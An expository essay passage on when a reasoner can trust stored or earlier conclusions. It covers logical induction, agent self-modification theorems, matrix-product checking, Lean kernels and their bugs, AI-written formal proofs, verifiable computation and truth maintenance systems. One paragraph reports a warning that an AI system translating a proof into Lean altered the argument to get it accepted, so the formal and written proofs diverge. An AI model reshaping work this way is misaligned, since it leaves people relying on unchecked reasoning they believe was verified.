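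Traders, which test the prices, are strategies for buying and selling shares each day based on prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficient if the time needed to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some power of n. It exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, where "possible" means not ruled out by the theorems produced so far.

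Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked $5. After that, every share it buys for 50 cents is worth a dollar, so its profit grows without limit.

Traders can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but can't prove or refute either sentence alone, and shares of A and B sell for 20 and 30 cents. A trader that buys ten of each spends $5. Once the proof of "A or B" arrives, those shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining possibility.

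A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This weakens the Dutch book standard used to defend conditionalization. Under the ordinary standard, a bookmaker can beat a mathematician just by knowing a theorem she hasn't found yet. The new criterion applies only to bookmakers with limited computing time, and it rules out only unlimited gains.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this criterion. The program combines efficient traders into one large trader, adding more of them over time and keeping each to a budget. On day n it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the total gain over all days can't exceed one dollar. The search always succeeds because traders must adjust their orders continuously as prices change. A trader that buys a share at one price and sells it at a higher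 price must therefore do neither at some price in between.

### Hardy and Ramanujan

The prices must eventually reflect any pattern that an efficient program can spot, because otherwise a trader could use that program to make money without limit. Suppose a fast program writes out a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, whose proofs may be enormously long. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows. If it didn't, a trader could keep buying underpriced theorems, wait for each proof and collect the difference.

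"Logical Induction" compares the fast program to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for brilliant results that he often didn't prove rigorously, and the inductor's prices to the opinions of G. H. Hardy, who worked with him. In the paper's version of the story, Hardy verifies enough of Ramanujan's claims to start trusting new ones, even when the proofs are far beyond what he can check.

A notebook could also take Ramanujan's role. If a fast program writes the entries and every line marked "proved" is a theorem, the inductor's price for each new line approaches 1, even if the inductor hasn't seen the proof or accepted the soundness scheme. If 2 percent of the lines are false, the price approaches 0.98, provided that PA can settle every line and no efficient rule can pick out lines with a different error rate. As in the witness model, the inductor trusts the source according to its record.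 If an efficient rule could find a pattern in the mistakes, such as more errors in lemmas with long statements, the prices would eventually reflect it.

An inductor comes to trust PA in a similar way. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, the probability the inductor assigns to "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. Its probability that PA is consistent, however, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can neither prove nor refute that statement. But if a fast program lists inconsistent theories, the probabilities the inductor assigns to their consistency approach 0, even when the shortest contradictions are very long.

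### What an inductor expects of its later prices

Two theorems describe how an inductor's present prices relate to its later ones. In both, f(n) is some day after day n. The first is called No Expected Net Update:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)].

Here Eₙ is an average using day n's prices, and ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. Today's price is the average of the prices the inductor expects later. This is close to van Fraassen's Reflection principle, but it holds only approximately, and the later prices differ from today's because the inductor has had longer to compute.

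The second theorem, Self-Trust, says roughly that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". On the supposition that it will later give Lemma 12 a probability above 0.95, the inductor should now give the lemma at least about 0.95, even if its present price is low.

A reasoner that could condition on its exact later probabilities should not always defer to them. Let L be the sentence "my later probability for this sentence is below 0.8", which Gödel's diagonal lemma provides. If the later probability is above 0.8, L is false, so the reasoner's probability for L, conditional on that, should be 0. Exact self-trust would require it to be at least 0.8.

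The later price of L ends up extremely close to 80 cents. If the price is below 80 cents, L is true and its share will pay a dollar, so traders buy. If it is 80 cents or above, L is false and the share is worthless, so they sell. No price would be stable if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents. But their orders must change continuously, so they act as though they could read the price only to limited precision. They can't tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on, and to any efficient trader L looks about 80 percent likely to be true. Ahrenbach's logics were inconsistent because they had no such intermediate value for the sentence "the agent doesn't know this sentence".

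The Self-Trust theorem avoids the problem by using a graded condition. Let g be 0 if the later price is at most p and 1 if it is above p + δ, where δ is a small positive number, and let it rise in a straight line between them. Let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem is then

Eₙ[1(φₙ) × g] ≳ p × Eₙ[g].

With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.01, a later price of 0.85 gets a weight of 1, but a price of 0.8001 gets a weight of only 0.01. The later price of L exceeds 0.8 by tiny amounts at most, so g is close to zero. The inequality then holds, with both sides close to zero. For an ordinary lemma whose later price could well be 0.85, g is 1 at that price, and the theorem meaningfully constrains the inductor's current beliefs. It constrains them little for later prices that the inductor already considers almost impossible, because both sides are then small whatever φ is.

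### What this implies about earlier prices

These results describe long-run behavior and don't specify a timescale. If PA proves a sentence such as Lemma 12, they guarantee that its price eventually approaches 1, but they guarantee nothing about its current price. Demski and colleagues note that an inductor's early prices can be almost anything. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", partly because it uses computing resources so inefficiently.

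Both self-trust theorems also concern later prices, whereas someone reading an old notebook wants to know about earlier ones. An inductor's present price already reflects the evidence in its earlier prices, because traders can use the whole price history. Suppose a lemma costs 60 cents today and cost 90 cents a month ago, and that three in four sentences with such a history turn out to be true. A trader could buy these sentences at 60 cents and make an average profit of 15 cents a share. If such opportunities kept arising, the trader could exploit the market. So once the inductor has learned the pattern, the old price is no reason to move today's price from 60 cents back towards 90.

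An inductor can use its earlier conclusions without proving them again. For the theorems φₙ on the fast program's list, the lowest price of φₙ from day n onward also approaches 1 as n grows. But the inductor has no reason to give its earlier prices extra weight. If it did, its current prices would be leaving out information that was readily available.

This holds because an inductor's stock of theorems only grows and its price history stays available. The mathematician, by contrast, has lost her proof, and a program that restarts with one line from its notes has lost far more, so an old credence can give them new information. If the program reads "Lemma 12, 0.98", it should judge the note by how often similar claims have turned out to be true, as Hardy judged Ramanujan's claims. The self-trust theorems don't cover that situation, and they can't justify assuming that the old figure was well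 calibrated.

### Trusting a later self to act

A reasoner can also trust its later self to make decisions. Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting a later agent if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that agent. This trust is always relative to a set of possible modifications. The definition covers the parent agent that ran into the Löbian obstacle when it tried to approve its successor, but the agents here compare expected results and don't need proofs.

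The agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An agent following this theory does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Suppose someone who predicts you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $10. If it lands tails, they give you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Once you see heads, paying just loses you $10, but before the toss a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average, so an agent following the theory pays.

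In one version of the theory, the agent chooses an entire policy at once, covering every situation it might face. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, assuming that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy in which a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron, there is another in which it only pretends to use the iron and then behaves exactly as the rewired robot would. The two policies are equally good, so the robot gains nothing by rewiring itself.

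The paper presents this result as unsatisfactory because the agent makes every decision in advance and has no later decision to trust. It aims for results that satisfy what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which allows for an agent that can't predict what its later self will do.

The other version chooses one action at a time, which can cause coordination problems. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions and can't remember on the second what it did on the first. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red on the other occasion, it does better on average by pressing red now. It can therefore end up pressing red both times and getting only $5, which would give it a reason to modify itself.

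The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as the action it would take itself. Given this and the earlier assumption about outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But Demski and colleagues complain that the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good. The theorem doesn't explain how the agent could come to believe this.

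A third theorem is an attempt to improve on the first two. The agent knows that its later choice will follow the same decision rule, but not which action the rule will select. The theorem allows only modifications that change a single response, and it still assumes that the agent's choices are well coordinated. It also assumes that the agent doesn't underestimate how good its best choice will be before it knows what that choice is. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

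Some researchers hope to use logical induction to describe an agent with more realistic limits, but they see two obstacles. Updateless decision theory relies on the agent's initial opinions, and a logical inductor's initial opinions are close to arbitrary. An inductor also assigns explicit probabilities to only finitely many sentences on any day, and a sentence that fully described its own beliefs would be longer than any of them.

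Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) describes his follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The first paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action that always works as intended, whereas the second gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS, he also plans to study when one logical inductor should trust another. One would represent human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other the progress of AI.

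A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the third theorem's assumption about the best choice. If the agent underestimates the value of that choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. The manuscript also gives conditions under which these errors, averaged over all rounds of learning, shrink to zero. The agent can meet them by continuing to try every combination of actions, though ever more rarely. Occasional rounds can still have a large error, which is a serious gap if a modification can't be undone, because the agent could make it in one such round.

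These results concern whether to leave a later agent alone. The mathematician can't modify her past self, so the closest question for her is whether to overrule what her past self wrote. Under updateless decision theory, an agent defers to its earlier opinions when choosing actions, but the theory doesn't require her to keep believing what she wrote. In mathematics, the earliest opinions are the ones formed with the least thought.

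### Estimates from heuristic arguments

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu take a different approach to uncertainty about mathematics in their 2022 paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent until they notice a connection. For example, about 1 in 14 numbers near a million is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about 1 in 191 values of n in that range. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to about 1 in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 1 in 127.

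A heuristic estimator would do this systematically. It would estimate a mathematical quantity from a set of arguments about it, and further arguments could raise or lower the estimate. The paper suggests that such an estimator might be able to trust itself without running into Löb's theorem. This is plausible because its conclusions would be estimates, and the proof of Löb's theorem relies on rules for combining theorems that estimates needn't obey.

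But the paper leaves open whether any estimator can meet the requirements it proposes, so it has no particular estimator whose self-trust it could prove. Even if Löb's theorem weren't an obstacle, an estimator that could describe its own output would face the sentence "my estimate for this sentence is below 0.8". If it answered 0.7, the sentence would be true, and if it answered 0.9, the sentence would be false. A logical inductor handles such sentences because no efficient trader can predict whether its price will be above or below 0.8. An estimator would need a similar limit on how precisely it could reason about its own answers.

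## Proofs and certificates that are cheap to check

A mathematician who finds only "Lemma 12 holds" in her notebook must either trust it or prove the lemma again. If she had also stored what computer scientists call a certificate, she could check the lemma with less work than it took to prove. In 1903, for example, Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 isn't prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Anyone who stores those two factors with the claim can confirm it by hand in a few minutes, without knowing how Cole found them or how often he made mistakes.

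### Freivalds's test

Some results can be checked without any extra record, as long as the reasoner keeps the inputs. Suppose a program multiplied two n × n matrices, A and B, and stored the product C. Later it needs C again and still has A and B. Checking C by multiplying A and B again, row by column, would take about n³ steps. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much quicker test.

The program tosses a coin n times to make a column r of 0s and 1s. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the final column with C times r. If C is AB, the two columns match. Each of the three multiplications is of a matrix by a single column, so it takes about n² steps.

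A wrong C can also pass by luck. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the program stored 51 in place of 50. It could then choose any of four columns:

| r | A times Br | C times r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | misses the error |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | misses the error |
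| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | catches the error |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | catches the error |

A trial misses a wrong product with probability at most one half, however large the matrices are. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some column j. In that entry's row, the two results differ by d times the jth coin toss, plus terms that don't involve that toss. Changing only that toss from 0 to 1 changes this difference by d, so at most one of the two outcomes can make the difference zero and hide the error. The chance that 20 independent trials all miss the error is at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

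For matrices with 10,000 rows, multiplying row by column takes a trillion multiplications, whereas 20 trials take about six billion steps. A correct product always passes. Each trial has an independent chance of catching an error, unlike a second reading of one's own proof. But the program must toss the coins after C is fixed, because someone who knew the tosses in advance could choose a wrong C that would pass. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, because a program that rounds its numbers has to tolerate small differences and could then miss small errors.

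How much time the test can save depends on how fast a program could recompute the product. By 2024 the best known methods took about n^2.371 operations for very large matrices, and many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2, in which case recomputing a product might take hardly longer than checking it. In November 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a proof by an unreleased model that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Other researchers had already re-proved the half of the result that OpenAI published in October, that methods this fast exist, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives one such method in full. Since no method can have an exponent below 9/4, the advantage of checking grows roughly as n^(1/4) or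 faster, so it at least doubles whenever n grows 16-fold. In practice the advantage is larger, because programs multiply matrices by simpler and slower methods.

### How a proof assistant reuses a theorem

Lemmas seldom come with a test like Freivalds's, but a complete formal proof can serve as a certificate for any theorem. A proof assistant is a program that checks such proofs step by step. Many follow the design of LCF, which Robin Milner built in the 1970s. In LCF, a theorem is a special kind of data that only one small part of the program, the kernel, can create. The kernel has a function for each rule of inference, such as one that takes the theorems "A → B" and "A" and returns "B". The rest of the program may search for proofs in any way and be full of mistakes, but it can get a theorem only by calling the kernel.

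If the program holds Lemma 12 as a theorem, the kernel must have derived it, so the program can reuse the lemma without rechecking it or keeping the proof. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Milner designed the programming language ML specifically to support proof assistants built this way. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this reuse, because the program has the lemma itself and not just a statement that the lemma is provable.

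This protection lasts only while the program controls its own data. Once it saves a theorem to a file, the theorem is only as trustworthy as the file, which someone could have altered by the time it is loaded again. The proof assistants Lean and Rocq keep the full proof, so a different program can check it from the beginning, but this takes a lot of memory. Machine Logic compares it to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, and adds that no independent checker is known to have caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted.

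### What a checked proof still depends on

A kernel is a program, so it can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that a number will always reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check part of one complicated kind of definition, so people could use such definitions to prove a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after someone isolated the bug.

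An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the false proof. It did check the part that the kernel skipped, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which the proof also exploited. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its code for these definitions followed the kernel's. A second checker therefore helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first, as they usually seem to. An AI system at OpenAI later found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught every one. His report, published two days after Machine Logic's complaint about spare cars, largely answers that complaint.

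Software outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in the routine that Lean uses to cut pieces out of text. The bug was unrelated to the kernel's logic, but it made Lean display tick marks beside a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The compiler that translates the kernel into machine code could also be faulty, as could the hardware. A reader can reduce these risks by running a second checker, built with a different compiler, on another computer.

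### Checkers with proofs of their own

Programmers can also prove that a checker never accepts an invalid proof. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light. They used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that every theorem Candle produces is valid in its logic, and their proof covers the machine code that runs. Mario Carneiro aims to do something similar for Lean with lean4lean. When the Collatz bug was discovered, his proof didn't yet cover the kind of definition that caused it, though de Moura thinks finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

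In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes looking for a faster method. He first tried to build a *verifying* checker, which would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic as it ran. Even if it had bugs, each proof it accepted would have come with its own justification. The extra bookkeeping made it too slow. He then supervised Anthropic's model Claude as it wrote a *verified* checker, con-leche, with a single proof that covers everything the checker will ever accept. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in Lean in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

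The proof about the proof checker con-leche shows that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that Lean's official kernel checked this proof and that the proof assumes the set theory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. Con-leche's compiler could still be faulty, so Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust, which has a separate compiler. He proved that the Rust version follows the same procedure, to guard against translation errors.

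Con-leche can recheck all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main library, in about 100 seconds. Under the rule for when to check, such a quick check is worthwhile even if very little is at stake. Some AI-written proofs are much larger, though. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes running out of memory while trying to check it. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

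### Whether the formal statement matches the claim

A proof checker doesn't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No one can prove a false statement, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the statement can still be proved. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, the statement would be provable but would cover no values of n.

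Even a short statement can depend on long definitions. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions, and considers the success of Axiom's proof the best evidence that they are right.

The formal and written versions of a result can also differ slightly. OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication allows methods that use division, but according to Maier the Lean version doesn't. The difference matters little for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, for numbers from any infinite field, avoiding division doesn't raise it. But the paper also proves that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, and anyone who wants to use that exact bound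 has to rely on the written proof.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument to get Lean to accept it. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. This doesn't matter to a mathematician who only wants to use the theorem, as long as the formal statement is right. But if she borrows a construction from the middle of the written proof, she may be relying on something Lean never checked.

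In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a mathematician says he believes results verified in Lean but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He is right that someone who accepts a result because Lean verified it is relying on testimony. But she can recheck the proof whenever she likes with several checkers written by different programmers, which she can't do when she relies on her earlier self for a proof she has forgotten.

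### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by its unreleased model on 372 mathematics problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. About 45 percent of the 722 came with Lean code, but Xena and Maier report that the three withdrawn ones had none.

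By itself, this is weak evidence that formal checking catches such errors, because all three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and a randomly placed mistake would have had a 55 percent chance of being in a paper without code. A better reason to trust the formal proofs is that a wrong sign usually makes a later step fail, so the kernel rejects the proof.

A paper that comes with code may still have an unchecked main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, Xena found that the code didn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Still, someone who assumed that Lean had checked a paper's main theorem because the paper came with Lean code would be wrong about one time in eight.

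### Programs that must prove their changes safe

A stored result can also become wrong because the program that uses it has changed. Amin proposes that self-modifying programs carry proofs, which could prevent this. In Amin's demonstration, a program can replace the rules by which it evaluates expressions, but only with a Lean proof that the change is a conservative extension, meaning it adds new behaviour without altering the old.

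For example, one change let a number act as an instruction to multiply, so (2 3 4) gave 24, while (+ 1 2) still gave 3. The system accepted this change because it came with the required proof. It rejected a second change, which would have doubled every numerical result, because no such proof exists. A stored value of 3 for (+ 1 2) is still correct after the first change, but the second would have made the program compute 6.

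A language model can propose both the change and its proof, because the kernel checks them. The program can also change the rules for admitting changes, but only if the new rules pass a check one level up. The person relying on the program still has to decide whether the required property is the right one. A conservative extension preserves old results, including any that were already wrong.

### Short proofs of long computations

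The Lean proofs discussed so far can run to millions of lines. In 2008 Paul Valiant asked whether a proof could stay short however long the computation was, and proposed incrementally verifiable computation as a solution. He imagined a calculation lasting many generations, in which each generation hands on the current state with a proof that it is correct, so that the next has a reason to continue.

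Suppose that after t steps the machine is in state sₜ and has a short proof that t correct steps lead there from the starting state. It takes another step, to sₜ₊₁, and then makes a new short proof of the statement

I have a valid proof for sₜ, and one correct step leads from sₜ to sₜ₊₁.

The machine can now delete the old proof. Whoever receives the millionth state checks one short proof instead of repeating a million steps. Valiant's own construction repeatedly merges proofs in pairs, so a million steps need only about 20 layers of proofs about proofs. Keeping the number of layers small matters because the security argument gets weaker with each one.

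The short proofs work somewhat like Freivalds's test. The machine encodes the record of its steps so that even one error affects a large part of the encoding, and checking a few random places would probably reveal it. The machine then computes a hash of the encoding, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if the encoding changes. The hash determines which places to check, so the machine can't pick places that would hide an error.

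The method relies on two main assumptions. The first is that finding a false proof that passes the check would take more computing power than anyone has, even though such proofs exist. The second is that whoever produces a proof that passes the check actually has the record it describes. Without the second assumption, proofs about proofs would be worthless. They would show only that a passing proof for the previous state exists, and one may well exist even if that state is wrong. Valiant introduced his version of this assumption as a new one and supported it with a construction that treats the hash function as perfectly random.

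Even if both assumptions hold, the proof shows only that the machine ran its program correctly from the given starting state, so it is just as valid if the program has a bug or the starting data are wrong. If the program is a reliable proof checker for PA and it accepted Lemma 12, the mathematician has excellent evidence that PA proves the lemma. She trusts PA, so that is enough for her, but Löb's theorem means it generally isn't enough for a machine that reasons only in PA.

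## Recording what each conclusion depends on

If the mathematician finds a mistake in the starting data of a computation, she can tell which of her results are now in doubt only if she knows what each one depends on. The provenance of a stored claim is a record of where it came from and what it depends on.

### When a stored result is safe to reuse

The simplest case is a program that caches a function's results. Suppose the function converts a price from dollars to euros using the day's exchange rate, which it reads from a file. After converting $200 once, the program stores the answer and looks it up the next time. This is safe if the function is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output, and if its inputs haven't changed. The exchange rate is an input as well as the price, so a cache that records only the price will return an outdated answer when the rate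 changes.

When both conditions hold, running the function again gains nothing because it would return the stored answer, even if a bug makes that answer wrong.

Build systems, which assemble software from source files, rely on the same reasoning. For each step, a modern build system can store a hash of everything the step is known to read, including the source files, the settings and the compiler version. On the next run it compares the hashes and repeats only the steps whose inputs have changed. Some build systems also compare outputs, because a changed premise doesn't always affect the conclusions built on it. If a programmer has edited only a comment, for example, the compiler may produce exactly the same file as before, and the steps that use this file don't need to run again.

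The mathematician could similarly write "uses Lemma 9" beside Lemma 12. But a lemma can have several proofs, and if one fails, another may still support it. To handle this, a record needs more structure than a list of inputs.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Jon Doyle described such a record in 1979 and called it a truth maintenance system. It works alongside a program that does the reasoning. Whenever that program infers something, the system stores the conclusion with a list of the beliefs it came from. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes the result as a cache of every inference the program has made. Doyle points out that the same method can track any information a program computes from other information, not only beliefs.

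The system marks a belief "in" if at least one of its reasons is valid, and "out" otherwise. A reason can require some beliefs to be in and others to be out, which allows for assumptions. For example, the mathematician might accept Lemma 9 as long as "Lemma 9 has a counterexample" is out.

Suppose her notebook contains six results. She accepts Lemmas 9 and 10 as assumptions and has derived the others from them. Then a colleague finds a counterexample to Lemma 9.

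| Result | Recorded reasons | After the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma 9 | assumed unless it has a counterexample | out |
| Lemma 10 | assumed unless it has a counterexample | in |
| Lemma 12 | follows from Lemma 9 | out |
| Lemma 13 | follows from Lemma 12; also follows from Lemma 10 | in |
| Lemma 14 | follows from Lemma 13 | in |
| Theorem | follows from Lemmas 12 and 13 together | out |

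Lemma 12 loses its only proof, so she drops it and the theorem that depends on it. Lemma 13 loses one of its two proofs, but the other uses only Lemma 10, so she keeps Lemma 13 and Lemma 14. Without a record of what each result depends on, she would have to either keep everything or recheck everything.

"Out" means only that she no longer has a reason to believe something. Lemma 12 may still be true, and if she finds a proof of it that doesn't use Lemma 9, both Lemma 12 and the theorem come back in. She doesn't have to prove the theorem again, because the system still records that it follows from Lemmas 12 and 13.

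The system also has to exclude circular support. Suppose she had noticed that the theorem implies Lemma 12 and had recorded that as a second reason for the lemma. After the counterexample, the lemma and the theorem could seem to support each other. Doyle's system marks both as out, because every belief that is in must have a chain of reasons that doesn't lead back to that belief.

However, the system can't check whether Lemma 12 follows from Lemma 9, because it treats sentences as symbols without internal structure and accepts whatever reasons the other program supplies. It also misses the dependence if the mathematician used Lemma 9 without noticing and never recorded it, just as a cache fails if it leaves out the exchange rate.

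### De Kleer's version

In Doyle's system, the mathematician can consider only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. If Lemmas 9 and 10 contradicted each other, the system would mark one as out, and she could no longer explore the consequences of each separately. De Kleer ran into this problem while writing programs to find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works and compares its predictions with measurements, so it constantly has to handle contradictory predictions.

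His system labels each conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. The label for Lemma 12 is {9}. Lemma 13 has two sets in its label, {9} and {10}, because either assumption is enough. The theorem needs both Lemmas 12 and 13, which gives {9} and {9, 10}, but the system drops the second set because Lemma 9 is enough by itself. To find which results still hold without Lemma 9, she looks for labels with at least one set that omits it. Lemmas 10, 13 and 14 have such labels, which matches the table.

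If a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the system records the set as a "nogood" and removes it from all labels, along with every larger set that contains it. If {9, 10} became a nogood, all six results would keep their labels, since none of them depends on both assumptions. She could still work out what follows from each assumption separately.

These records also save work. De Kleer gives a puzzle with three variables, each either 0 or 1, and one slow calculation for each variable. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 slow calculations. A program that abandons a combination as soon as it fails, and keeps each result until it backtracks past it, needs 14. With dependency records it needs six, one for each value of each variable, because it never repeats a calculation.

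The drawback is that n assumptions can combine in 2ⁿ ways, so 30 assumptions allow more than a billion combinations. De Kleer's system doesn't list them all, but it is designed to find every solution to a problem, and he says controlling it takes extra work when a program needs only one.

### Whether a rational person needs such records

*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes two approaches that bear on whether people should keep records like these in their heads. On the foundations approach, a rational agent believes something if and only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. On the coherence approach, a belief is judged by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs, regardless of where it came from.

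Gilbert Harman defended a coherence theory in his 1986 book *Change in View*. He argued that people generally can't remember their reasons for their beliefs and shouldn't try to, because it would clutter their minds with unneeded information. If rationality required them to keep track of their reasons, they would have to abandon most of what they believe. He held instead that a person should give up a belief when she positively believes that her reasons for it were bad. This is close to McGrath's response to the problem of forgotten evidence.

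In one of Harman's examples, Karen, a student, receives aptitude scores that are high for science and music and low for history and philosophy. She has had good grades in history and poor ones in music, so she concludes that the history course was easy and that she didn't work hard enough at music. Days later, she learns that the scores belonged to someone else. On a foundations theory, she should drop everything she inferred from the scores. On Harman's theory, she may keep her beliefs about her talents and her courses unless she realises that her only reasons for them came from the scores. Those beliefs still fit together and explain her grades.

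*The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors, 2011; first published in 1990) compares the two approaches. Gärdenfors developed the best-known coherence theory with Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson. It holds that someone who gives up a belief should otherwise change her mind as little as possible. Logic alone doesn't determine what else she should give up, so Gärdenfors and Makinson added a ranking of how firmly she holds each belief. Let R be "these scores are mine" and M be "I have a talent for music". When Karen gives up R, she keeps M only if she held "R or M" more firmly than R. If M had no support apart from R, she had no more reason to believe "R or M" than to believe R, so she gives up M too. If a teacher had also praised her playing, she could keep M.

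The ranking can therefore partly replace a dependency record. But to rank "R or M" correctly, Karen has to know whether she had any other reason to believe M. If she has forgotten, the theory still gives an answer, but it may not reflect what her belief was based on.

Harman's concern about clutter is more convincing for useless information than for records of what a conclusion depends on. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) notes that he used it to argue that people needn't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Most of those consequences are useless. "Lemma 12 uses Lemma 9" is more useful, because it could save the mathematician from building on a false lemma, and it takes only a few seconds to write in a notebook. Harman may still be right that she needn't memorise it.

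Under Harman's rule, the record also determines whether she should give up Lemma 12 when she hears that Lemma 9 is false. She may keep Lemma 12 if she has no record that it depends on Lemma 9.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

People can keep a conclusion even after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments, one with 60 female high school students and the other with 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and heard that they had done well or badly. The experimenters then explained that they had decided the results at random beforehand. The participants still rated their abilities partly in line with the false results. In the second experiment, other students who watched both the task and the explanation also kept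 their impressions of the participants.

The experimenters had assigned the results at random, so the groups should have been about equally able on average. If those who were told they had succeeded still rated themselves higher, at least one group was misjudging its ability. This doesn't show which individuals were wrong, or that any had ignored the explanation.

Ross and colleagues also tried a "process" debriefing, in which they told participants how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them. This mostly removed participants' false beliefs about their own abilities. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) report that other early studies also found that standard debriefings generally couldn't completely undo the effects of several kinds of deception. Later researchers therefore tried explaining how the false feedback worked, or giving each participant a longer, more personal debriefing. Miketta,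 who has studied feedback that threatens people's self-esteem, observes that most debriefings only retract the false information.

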